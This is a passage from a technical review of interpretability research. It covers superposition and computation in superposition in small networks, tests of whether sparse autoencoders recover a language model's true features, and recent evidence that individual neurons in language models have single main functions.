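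For the main experiment, they took 1.6 million samples from Wikipedia, each with 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The features were the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding very common ones such as prepositions, and each feature had a value of 1 if its word occurred in the sample. The network had the same equation as in 2022. Its vectors for the months formed a circle, and a linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98 even though no two of these vectors were perpendicular.

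The network also relied on the ReLU for other words. When the input contained only "Beatles", the network reconstructed almost none of it. On real samples, R² for "Beatles" was above 0.5 because related words, such as the band members' surnames, raised the output for it. In 81% of the samples that contained "Beatles", the network reconstructed it better than from the word alone. When the related words appeared without "Beatles", the negative constant and the ReLU suppressed the false output.

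In a network with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and another 4,073 were in non-linear superposition. These word counts depend on a lenient threshold of 0.5, which leaves up to half of a word's variance unexplained.

Correlations also produced clusters of words on the same topic. The clusters were clear with 200 dimensions, weaker with 800, and clear again with 800 when weight decay was added. But even words with an R² below 0.3 were in sensible clusters, so finding a word's vector near those of related words doesn't show that the network can recover the word.

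A circle can also form without correlations. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, using each pair of numbers only once, so no two numbers occurred together more often than any others. A circle still appeared because the network used the sine and cosine of an angle for each number. To find out why a circle exists, researchers need to look at the data and the task as well as the geometry.

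### From storing to computing

The networks described so far only had to reproduce their input. A layer performs computation in superposition if it computes more separate non-linear functions than it has neurons.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compute the absolute value of each feature, which takes two ReLU neurons per feature because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three features and six neurons, the network learned exactly this solution. With 100 features and 40 neurons, two neurons per feature would cover only 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, individual neurons helped compute the absolute values of several features.

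In one pattern they found, a neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂), and the network multiplies the result by ½ for the first output and by 2 for the second. If only x₂ is active, with the value −1, the neuron's activation is ½. This contributes the correct value of 1 to the second output and an error of ¼ to the first. If only x₁ is active, with the value 1, the first output is correct but the second receives an error of 4. Another neuron then pushes the second output below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to zero.

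This example came from training, but it doesn't show how much a layer can compute in general. Hänni and colleagues (2024) gave a construction for that, which Shi and colleagues outline in their survey. The input consists of m yes-or-no features, only a few of which are active. For every pair of features, it must be possible to read from the layer whether both are active. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the features and computes

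ReLU(number of active features in its subset − 1)

To read "cat and happy", we average all neurons connected to both features. Each of these neurons outputs 1 if only "cat" and "happy" are active, and 0 if only one of the two is active. If "cat" and "French" are active, any of these neurons that are also connected to "French" wrongly output 1, but most aren't, so the average stays low.

For a fixed error and a fixed number of active features, the required number of neurons grows only as a power of log m, while the number of pairs grows as m². But the power is large. For a million features, (log₂ m)⁸ is about 25 billion, so the theorem describes growth but is of little use for layers of realistic size. If the features are stored in superposition, the required number of neurons grows roughly as √m.

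Computing features can still take far more neurons than storing them takes dimensions. Adler and Shavit (2024) considered a network that must be able to compute any ordering of a list of K such pairs, given the right weights. There are K! orderings, so the weights must hold about K log K bits. A layer with N neurons has about N² weights, so if the number of layers and the precision are fixed, N must be at least of order √(K log K). Storing the K answers takes only about log K dimensions if few features are active. The bound doesn't apply to a network that computes a single fixed function, such as the one for all pairs.

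Hänni and colleagues also showed that suitable random layers already make all these pairs readable with a small error. A successful probe for "cat and happy" is therefore weak evidence that training produced a mechanism for computing it.

### A hundred functions from fifty neurons

Dan Braun and colleagues (2025; a different Braun from the steering experiments) seemed to have found a trained network that computes in superposition. It had 50 ReLU neurons and 100 input features, each usually zero and otherwise random between −1 and 1. For each feature, the network had to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). A residual connection supplied xᵢ, so the neurons had to supply ReLU(xᵢ).

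Without sharing neurons, the network could compute 50 of these functions exactly and ignore the other 50. When an ignored feature is active, it is positive half the time, and the mean squared error is ½ × ⅓ = 1/6. Averaged over all features, this naive solution has a loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. On sparse inputs the trained network had a lower loss, which suggested that it was computing more than 50 functions.

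Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a detail of the architecture. The network first multiplied its input by a fixed random matrix E, which gave every feature a vector of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions. It read the output back with the transpose of E. Since random vectors overlap slightly, the residual connection returned EᵀEx, which is not quite x. The neurons had to make up the difference, so their actual target was

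ReLU(x) + Mx, with M = I − EᵀE

The term Mx mixes a little of every feature into the targets for the others. Three experiments tested whether it accounted for the low loss:

- With M = 0, the network did no better than the naive solution on sparse inputs.
- When they took a network trained with the mixing term and continued training without it, the loss immediately returned to the naive level. This rules out the explanation that the term only helps training find a good solution.
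- With random matrices M of increasing size, the loss fell until the entries had a standard deviation of about 0.03, then rose again.

Bhagat and colleagues also built weights from a factorisation of M alone. These weights beat the naive solution but not the trained network, so they didn't fully explain how the network worked. Shi and colleagues add that the curves come from single runs without error bars. Still, if the advantage disappears when the targets are only ReLUs, the original comparison isn't evidence for computation in superposition.

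### Changing the loss

Removing the mixing term left open whether any training would make 50 neurons compute 100 ReLUs. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (July 2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim minimised the average fourth power of the errors instead of their squares. They also removed the residual connection, so the target was exactly ReLU(x), and made each feature active with a probability of 2%. Heimersheim is a co-author of all three papers in this dispute.

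A loss that raises errors to the fourth power, instead of squaring them, gives large errors more weight relative to small ones. Suppose a network can either compute half of its functions exactly and get the rest wrong by e, or get all of them wrong by a smaller amount e′. The second option has the lower loss if e′ is below 0.71e with squared errors, or below 0.84e with fourth powers.

The squared loss again produced the naive solution. With fourth powers, the network learned all 100 features about equally well. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured how evenly the features were learned by dividing the standard deviation of their errors by the mean error. This ratio is 1 if half of the errors are zero and the other half are equal. It was 0.999 for squared errors and between 0.028 and 0.046 for the exponents 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, with little variation across ten runs.

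They also worked out most of the mechanism. The input weights fall into two groups, one around 0.34 and the other around −0.02. Each feature has large weights to between five and seven neurons, a set they call its codeword. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords.

If a feature has the value 0.8, the neurons in its codeword reach about 0.27. The others receive about −0.016, which the ReLU sets to zero. If the value is −0.8, the codeword neurons are at zero and the others at only about 0.016. So a strong signal appears only for positive values, as a ReLU requires. The decoder identifies the feature from the set of active neurons. Fifty neurons have more than two million subsets of five, so 100 codewords that overlap very little are easy to find.

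In the swap test, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations that one feature produced in its codeword and moved them to another feature's codeword, for every pair with codewords of equal length. The other feature then had the largest output in 100% of cases. This shows that the output depends mainly on which neurons are active, and much less on their exact activation strengths.

The decoder is close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights. A pseudoinverse is the standard way to undo a linear map as well as possible. Flattened into vectors, the two matrices had a cosine similarity of 0.996, and replacing the trained decoder with the pseudoinverse raised the loss by only 15%.

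They then rebuilt the network from its codewords and three numbers: one weight inside codewords, one weight outside them, and the decoder's scale. The table compares the fourth-power loss of several such networks with that of the trained network.

| Network | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Three numbers, trained codewords | 1.13 |
| Three numbers, designed codewords with little overlap | 1.12 |
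| Three numbers, random codewords | 1.90 |
| 50 features exact, a constant added for the rest | about 26 |
| 50 features exact, the rest ignored | about 28 |
| Random network | about 56 |

The designed codewords had five neurons each, with every neuron in the same number of codewords. They worked as well as the trained ones, so the choice of neurons matters little as long as the codewords share few of them. Some details remain unexplained, including part of the variation in weights within codewords. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that neurons in more codewords have smaller weights, but this accounts for only about two thirds of the variation.

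Low loss is only a small part of this evidence. Dan Braun and colleagues' network also beat the naive solution, and Bhagat and colleagues found that it responded to all 100 features about equally, but neither result ruled out the mixing term as the explanation. The new network has no such term, and the swap test and the reconstruction from three numbers show how its neurons are used for several features at once. Together, these results make computation in superposition a much better explanation.

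The network still only approximates the functions. Its outputs are about 19% too small, because reducing them also reduces the interference on inactive features. If we require every positive output to be within 10% of the correct value, the naive solution computes 50 functions and this one computes none. As with storing features, the number of functions a layer computes depends on the error we accept.

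### Other losses and other tasks

Borobia and colleagues examined how the loss affects larger networks, with twice as many features as neurons. They calculated that a linear classifier can detect every feature from the inputs to the neurons' ReLUs as long as the number of active features is below the value in the table.

| Neurons | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with fourth powers | 4.49 | 6.02 | 8.04 | 10.51 |
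| Untrained, random vectors | 3.16 | 4.43 | 6.24 | 8.91 |
| Trained with squares | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.07 |

When networks were trained to minimize squared errors, some features had such short vectors that a classifier could not reliably detect them once a second feature was active. Training on fourth powers of the errors avoided this, but random vectors already provided most of the capacity. The trained networks' advantage over random vectors shrank from 42% with 50 neurons to 18% with 400. All networks were trained for the same number of steps, so the largest ones may have needed more training.

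Squared errors don't always prevent sharing. They produced superposition in the 2022 model, and Newgas (2025) found in *Compressed Computation* that they can also lead to shared computation. Newgas trained a network of 1,000 neurons on the task of Hänni and colleagues, with 100 inputs, exactly three of them active, and 4,950 pairs of inputs.

Only three of these pairs have both features active on any given input, so a network that always output "no" would be right 99.9% of the time. To prevent this, Newgas weighted the loss so that pairs with zero, one and two active features counted equally.

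The network learned to give each input one of two weights at every neuron, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. In the mechanism Hänni and colleagues had proposed, each neuron instead connects to a few inputs. For any pair of inputs, the learned weights divide the neurons into four groups. With a constant of 0.05 and no other active inputs, their activations are as follows.

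| Active inputs | Weights 0.1 and 0.1 | Weights 0.1 and −0.25 | Weights −0.25 and 0.1 | Weights −0.25 and −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Only the first | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the outer two columns, subtracting the inner two and multiplying by four gives 1 if both inputs are active and 0 otherwise. Other active inputs add noise, which the network reduces by averaging over the many neurons in each group. Every neuron contributes to every output, so a search for small groups of neurons that each compute one function would miss this mechanism.

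The solution also depended on sparsity. With about ten or more active inputs, training often led to a much simpler rule, especially in networks with no more neurons than inputs. The output for a pair was about 0.4 times the number of active inputs in that pair, a linear function that doesn't compute whether both are active.

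## Does a sparse dictionary find features that the model really has?

Researchers know the features of a toy model because they chose them. To get a list of features for a language model, they usually train a sparse autoencoder. People often call the entries of its dictionary "the model's features". That name combines three claims: that a few entries at a time are enough to rebuild the activations, that another training run would find the same entries, and that the model computes with them.

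### How a sparse autoencoder works

For an activation vector h, the autoencoder computes

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder, in the first line, takes one inner product for each entry, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero. The decoder multiplies each entry's vector, which is a column of W_dec, by the entry's value in z and adds up the results. Each entry therefore has a probe vector in the encoder and a representation vector in the decoder. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of

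‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. The decoder's vectors have a fixed length of 1 because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every value and doubling the length of every vector.

The penalty also makes the values too small. If one entry accounts for the whole activation vector with strength 1, and the autoencoder gives that entry the value z, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2. TopK autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest values for each input. Two other common variants are BatchTopK, which keeps the largest values across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each entry.

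This design assumes that activations are sums of fixed vectors, that only a few of these vectors contribute to any one input's activation, and that an inner product and a threshold are enough to read each value. *From Flat to Hierarchical* adds the assumption that the vectors are nearly perpendicular. Training doesn't test these assumptions, because it produces a dictionary for any set of vectors, so researchers have to evaluate the dictionary afterwards.

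### What the reconstruction leaves out

The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The dictionaries had 73,728 entries for 2,304 dimensions, with 80 to 320 entries active at a time, and the explained variance was 0.85. This still leaves a typical error of about 0.39 (√0.15) times the typical distance between an activation and the average activation.

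Some of what an autoencoder leaves out affects the model's predictions. In Vompa's experiment, a standard autoencoder's reconstructions raised the loss of Qwen3-4B by 0.100. In natural logarithms, the usual unit, this means that the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell by about 10%. Many papers report a number that makes the error look smaller. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the rise in loss from using the reconstruction, divided by the rise from replacing the activations with zeros. The second rise can be very large. If it were 10, a rise of 0.1 from the reconstruction would count as an error of only 1%.

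Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that the dictionary's entries match the true features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial vectors with 100 dimensions, each a sum of about 20 out of 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Four types of autoencoder reached an explained variance of 0.71, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four found mainly the most frequent features. When every feature was equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK had entries with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200.

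Features are probably harder to recover from these data than from a real layer. With random vectors, 20 active features in 100 dimensions cause a typical interference of √(20/100), or about 0.45, compared with 0.26 for 160 active features in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. So the recovery rates may not apply to language models. The experiment still shows that explained variance is a poor guide to recovery, since two cases with the same explained variance had recovery rates of 7% and 43%.

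Gemma's true features are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with partly random ones. In one version, the decoder's vectors kept their random starting values. In another, they could change, but their cosine similarity with those values had to stay at 0.8 or more. In a third, the encoder's vectors stayed random.

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
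| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well a written explanation predicts when an entry is active | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| How well single entries match known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| How precisely edits to entries change the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The middle version is less random than it sounds and can still learn a good deal. A vector that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can also reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point. The results don't show that trained entries are meaningless, but anyone who cites scores like these as evidence that a dictionary has found the model's features would have to explain why partly random dictionaries do almost as well.

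### Different seeds, different entries

If a layer has one true list of features, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should both find it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders with 32,768 entries each on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both received the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. An algorithm then paired the entries of one with those of the other, one to one, to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

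Dictionaries trained with different random seeds shared only 42% of their entries. For dictionaries with 131,072 entries on Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%. Among nine Pythia dictionaries trained with different seeds, about 35% of the entries in one appeared in none of the other eight. The overlap was smaller for larger dictionaries and for those with more active entries, and it grew with longer training. Older autoencoders with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty were more stable across seeds than TopK autoencoders.

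Many of the unshared entries looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1, but its cosine similarity to its partner from the other seed was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at which entries vary. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 entries on GPT-2's residual stream. On average, an entry reappeared in 75% of the other runs, by a looser rule that compares only decoder vectors. Most entries recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones mattered much less. Removing them from the reconstruction did less damage to explained variance and to GPT-2's predictions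 than removing a quarter as many stable ones. (The unequal numbers roughly compensate for the fact that unstable entries are active less often.)

Together, however, the unstable entries filled a region that was similar from seed to seed and had fewer dimensions than the stable entries did. For example, suppose two dictionaries each have three vectors in the same plane, 120 degrees apart, but one set is rotated by 60 degrees. Every vector's closest match then has a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no entry counts as shared, although both dictionaries cover the same plane. In such cases the layer has a reproducible structure, but the choice of vectors within it is arbitrary. Neurons at least avoid this ambiguity, because they are part of the model.

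### Splitting and absorption

The entries also depend on the size of the dictionary. In feature splitting, several specific entries in a larger dictionary replace one general entry in a smaller one. In feature absorption, the general entry remains but stays inactive on some inputs that fit it. For example, an entry for words that start with L may not activate on "lion" because the dictionary has a separate entry for that word.

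The pressure towards sparsity can make a dictionary combine features that the model represents separately and omit features that the model has, as Peng and colleagues illustrate with cats and dogs. Suppose a model represents "pet", "cat" and "dog" along three perpendicular vectors of length 1, so that a text about a cat has the activation vector a_pet + a_cat. A dictionary with one entry per feature needs two active entries with a total value of 2 to represent this vector. A single entry along (a_pet + a_cat)/√2 gives the same vector with a value of about 1.41. If the dictionary also has a combined entry for dogs, it doesn't need one for pets, so a researcher might find no pet entry even though the model has a separate direction for pets. If the dictionary keeps a pet entry for rabbits and hamsters, that entry can stay inactive on cats and dogs.

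*From Flat to Hierarchical* found that, on artificial data with parent and child features, standard autoencoders failed to reproduce how the vectors at different levels of the hierarchy were arranged. An encoder that subtracts one dictionary entry at a time did better. The most successful encoder in Vompa's test on Qwen3-4B also subtracts entries one at a time.

### Interpretable entries from random networks

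Heap and colleagues tested whether a model must be trained for its dictionary to look interpretable. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained autoencoders on the activations and had a language model write explanations for 100 entries from each autoencoder, one per entry. They then gave the language model texts with some tokens marked and had it judge from the explanation whether those tokens were the ones that activated the entry.

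In the larger models, the explanations scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models. In a control, each token got a new random vector every time it occurred, so nothing in the activations consistently identified the token. The scores fell to about chance.

Part of the reason may be that text is already sparse, since any one passage contains few of the language's words. Multiplying by a matrix preserves this structure. If f(x) = Az(x), then Wf(x) = (WA)z(x) for any matrix W, which has the same sparse values with new vectors. In small simulations by Heap and colleagues, random non-linear layers also preserved this structure and sometimes seemed to strengthen it.

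The two kinds of network did differ in what their entries responded to. Entries from random networks were mostly active on one token, such as "small" or "papers", at every depth. In trained networks, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. So training adds something an autoencoder can detect, but an average interpretability score doesn't show it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns about this kind of false positive.

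### A theory in which the true dictionary exists

In October 2026, Peng and colleagues proposed a theory which postulates that a layer has an exact sparse dictionary of M vectors, at most K of which are active on any input. The theory predicts much of this variation even though it assumes that a true dictionary exists.

When the conditions that make features atomic hold, no other dictionary of the same size can describe the layer exactly with K active entries, and a smaller dictionary needs at least 2K active entries on some inputs.

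The case K = 2 shows why a rival of the same size must be identical. Inputs that contain only features 1 and 2 fill a plane. The rival dictionary can produce only finitely many planes, one for each pair of its vectors, so one of them must be this plane. The same is true of the plane for features 1 and 3. These two planes meet in a line along a₁. Two of the rival's planes meet only at zero unless they share a vector, so the rival must contain a vector along this line.

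For almost every choice of vectors, a smaller dictionary does much worse than 2K. Peng and colleagues prove that one with M′ vectors needs at least

1 + (d − 1)(M − M′)/M

active entries on some inputs, as long as M′ is larger than d. In a layer with 3,072 dimensions, leaving out 10% of the vectors pushes this number up to 309.

Real autoencoders are probably smaller than M and only approximate the activations. The recovery principle, the paper's second theorem, covers this case. It assumes that the autoencoder allows exactly K active entries, that its error is within a constant factor of the best possible, and that no feature depends on another to occur. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs that contain feature i, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all features except the m most common. A dictionary of size m then has an entry that closely matches feature i whenever

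pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C doesn't depend on m or M. T(m) shrinks as the dictionary grows, so larger dictionaries recover more features, starting with the most common.

Peng and colleagues compare this to inventing a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, they would have to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree", which is no shorter than using separate words for trees and sidewalks.

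The guarantee is weak in practice. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the theorem covers a number of features proportional to √m, where m is the dictionary size. A dictionary 100 times as large would then have only ten times as many guaranteed features. In simulations, autoencoders recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

The theory makes three predictions:

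- Many entries in a small dictionary have matches in all larger ones.
- Dictionaries trained on different data share many entries.
- Large enough dictionaries have entries for both parent and child features, such as "pet" and "cat".

The last prediction needs a separate theorem because cats never occur without pets. This theorem guarantees less. For any λ ≥ 0,

z_pet a_pet + z_cat a_cat = (z_pet + λz_cat) a_pet + z_cat (a_cat − λa_pet)

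Both sides use two entries, and each entry is active on the same texts as before. We can therefore use the dictionary to tell which texts mention cats, but not which vector "cat" contributes. This is a limitation for steering, because adding a_cat − λa_pet would make the text less about pets.

### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, for example to find similar documents. They trained TopK autoencoders of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 entries, on about 90 million texts. The number of active entries, k, rose from 32 in the smallest to 128 in the largest. They counted two entries as a match if their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and each entry could have only one partner in each comparison.

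The table shows the share of entries that have a match in every larger dictionary. In the last two columns, the smaller dictionary also had k = 128.

| Entries | Gemini | Nemotron | Gemini, k = 128 | Nemotron, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 43.2% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 58.7% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 39.3% | 41.5% |

Chance can't explain this, because in 3,072 dimensions the best match for a random vector among 131,072 others would have a cosine similarity of about 0.09. In the larger dictionaries, common entries were much more likely to persist than rare ones, as the theory predicts.

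But the real dictionaries were much less stable than the ideal case. Peng and colleagues also ran simulations in which the postulate was true by construction, with 4,096 features, eight of them active at a time. When they compared entries by the inputs on which they were active, with a threshold of 0.8, 94–96% of the entries persisted. In the real dictionaries with 4,096 entries, 60% (Gemini) and 66% (Nemotron) persisted by the same kind of comparison, even with a more lenient threshold of 0.7. The postulate may be only roughly true of these models, k may have been wrong, or even the largest dictionary may have been far too small.

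For the second prediction, they trained dictionaries with 16,384 entries on five collections of text. Any two dictionaries for the same model shared between 26% and 59% of their entries. Some collections overlapped, but two pairs had no dataset in common. For principal components, the share was mostly 0% and never above 15%.

PCA is an easy baseline to beat because when two components explain almost the same amount of variance, a small change in the data can rotate them freely within their plane. Dictionaries trained on an embedding model with random weights would be a stronger control. Heap and colleagues' results suggest that simple properties of the text survive random layers, and those properties might also recur across collections.

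To test the third prediction, the team used words labelled by their first letters, cities labelled by country and continent, and species labelled by their place in the tree of life. They used one part of the data to choose the best entry for each label and tested it on the rest. At every level of all three hierarchies, one of the two largest dictionaries had the highest average accuracy. No dictionary could reliably detect continents until the text asked which continent the city was in.

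For the letter "a", a parent feature disappears and then returns. The table gives the share of words on which the best entry for "starts with a" was active.

| Entries | Words with ab- | Words with ah- | Words with ap- | Words with as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

In the dictionary with 2,048 entries, more specific entries had taken over most words with ab-, ap- and as-, and their vectors mixed the general and specific directions. In the largest dictionary, the two directions were separate. This fits the explanation with cats and dogs, but the largest dictionary also allowed four times as many active entries. When Peng and colleagues raised k to 128 in the smaller dictionaries, the dip disappeared, so they suspect that splitting comes mainly from limiting active entries too strictly. The choice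 of k is crucial because nobody knows K in a real model, and a poor choice of k can hide a feature.

### Stability is not use

The theory gives a good answer to part of the objection about seeds. When Peng and colleagues retrained three Gemini dictionaries with new seeds, the share of matching entries fell from 91.8% with 512 entries to 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768. Paulo and Belrose had seen the same decline and described larger dictionaries as diverging. But the number of matching entries in Peng and colleagues' dictionaries rose from 470 to 3,564 and then 17,856. The recovery principle predicts this increase, even if the number of non-matching entries grows faster.

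It is less clear what the unstable entries are. Under the atomic theory, they are rare features or mixtures that a larger dictionary would resolve. If Gerasimov and colleagues are right that many of them are arbitrary choices of vectors within a shared subspace, a larger dictionary may only divide that subspace more finely. Researchers could compare these explanations by tracking one dictionary's unstable entries through larger dictionaries, trained with several seeds at each size.

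Tests of whether dictionaries agree don't resolve the objections about reconstruction error or random networks. Several dictionaries can share most of their entries and still miss the same part of the activations. Their shared entries can also track properties of the text that no trained computation depends on. Only interventions can show that a model uses an entry. They would need to work better than interventions with a partly random dictionary, because partly random dictionaries did as well as fully trained ones on edits in Gemma.

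Embedding models are a poor place to look for such use because their vector is the final output, so no later layers respond to it. Other software compares it with the vectors of other texts. Peng and colleagues suggest residual streams, which later layers do read, as a natural next test. In the 96 dictionaries for GPT-2, many residual-stream entries recur across seeds, but this doesn't show whether they persist in larger dictionaries or whether lost parent features return.

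## Are single neurons already meaningful units?

Unlike the entries of a sparse dictionary, a model's neurons don't depend on a random seed or on a researcher's choice of dictionary size. If most neurons were meaningful on their own, researchers could trace a model's computation through them without first training a second network. In autumn 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and in Anthropic's Fellows Program published evidence that this may work in large language models, though most of the field had for years thought it hopeless.

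### Why a neuron differs from other directions

Unlike the residual stream, the space of an MLP's neurons has a privileged basis, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons have the sums 1 and −1 before a ReLU, which turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we instead rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees to get (√2, 0), apply the ReLU, and rotate back, we get (1, −1) again. The neurons' axes are therefore part of what the layer computes, while any other set of axes is the researcher's choice. This is a reason to study individual neurons, but it doesn't guarantee that each one has a single meaning.

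Many current language models use a type of neuron called SwiGLU, which has two weight vectors, g and u. Its activation is

a = SiLU(⟨g, h⟩) × ⟨u, h⟩

where SiLU(t) = t/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is close to t for large positive t and close to zero for large negative t. The first factor works as a gate. When the gate is open, the sign of ⟨u, h⟩ determines whether the activation is positive or negative. Researchers call each sign a pole of the neuron, and the two poles can respond to different things.

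A neuron with activation a adds a times a fixed vector w to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because the context determines how much of the vector it adds, and with which sign. Every MLP's output therefore has the form f(x) = Az(x), even before training, so this form isn't evidence that the activations match anything a person could name.

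### Testing whether a feature has its own neuron

Sparse probing is one way to look for features aligned with a single neuron. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) applied it to language models in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They trained linear probes that could use only k neurons and varied k. If the best single neuron predicts a feature about as well as a probe on the whole layer, the feature is close to aligned with that neuron. If accuracy keeps rising up to 50 neurons, the feature's value is distributed among many of them.

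A random rotation is a useful control for a sparse probe, but not for an ordinary one. In a layer with 4,096 neurons, rotation spreads a feature from one neuron across all of them, typically with about 1/64 of its value in each, so a probe that reads only one neuron (k = 1) should fail. If the probe does equally well before and after the rotation, the original neurons were no better than random directions for predicting that feature.

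These tests check whether a given feature is aligned with a single neuron. Most of the work from 2026 addresses a different question, which is how to describe what a given neuron detects. Suppose ten neurons each detect a different make of car. Each is easy to describe, but none is aligned with the feature "car", which a probe can read only by combining all ten.

### The cat and car neuron

The older view, that neurons mix unrelated concepts, draws heavily on work with InceptionV1, an image model from 2014. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020, *Zoom In*, a paper by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others, also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog-detecting neurons. Superposition became the leading explanation for this mixing.

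Neurons in language models also looked hard to interpret. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that in 2023 Bricken and colleagues gave the median neuron of their one-layer transformer a score of 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI used a language model to explain neurons that same year, and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson still described the neuron basis as polysemantic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, with each activation contributing to several features depending on the context.

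*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet, another early image model, with a different set of directions, the principal components. It found that explanations based on the principal components were more complete and easier to understand.

### Poles with one main job

In October 2026 Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argued that the field, including Cammarata's own earlier work, had misread this evidence. For example, the cat and car neuron detects V shapes, according to 高 (2026) in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a report for the Chinese technology site Leiphone. Pointed fox faces, flames and jets of water from a fireboat also activate its positive pole, and round things activate its negative pole. Researchers had studied the neuron by generating an image that activated it as strongly as possible. Because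 the training data contained so many cats and dogs, the generated images picked up whiskers and fur that had little to do with what the neuron detects.

Cammarata gives a similar explanation for the dog neurons. No later neuron uses the combination that supposedly encoded the car, so the combination does not represent "car" to any part of the network.

Older architectures also made neurons harder to interpret. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. The AlexNet result may therefore be weaker evidence about newer models.

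Cammarata reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, in which about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata warns against taking these numbers too precisely, because they depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still be included. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some apparent exceptions arose because a tool used only the preceding text. Several of the Titanic neuron's seemingly unrelated activations occurred where the next word was "boat".

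Cammarata attributes most of the remaining variety to recursive generalization, in which a neuron first detects one pattern, then related patterns, then patterns related to those. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last would conclude that the neuron mixes unrelated things.

This explanation is difficult to test on a finished network, because people can find a chain of associations between almost any two concepts. 高 describes a neuron that links rapeseed flowers to dogs and broccoli through yellow things, round things and things found in fields. Following a neuron through training is a better test, because the neuron should respond to "diy" before "do it yourself" if the explanation is right. Cammarata has done this with several neurons and reports that the pattern held everywhere. Correctly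 predicting which concept a neuron will respond to next would be even stronger evidence.

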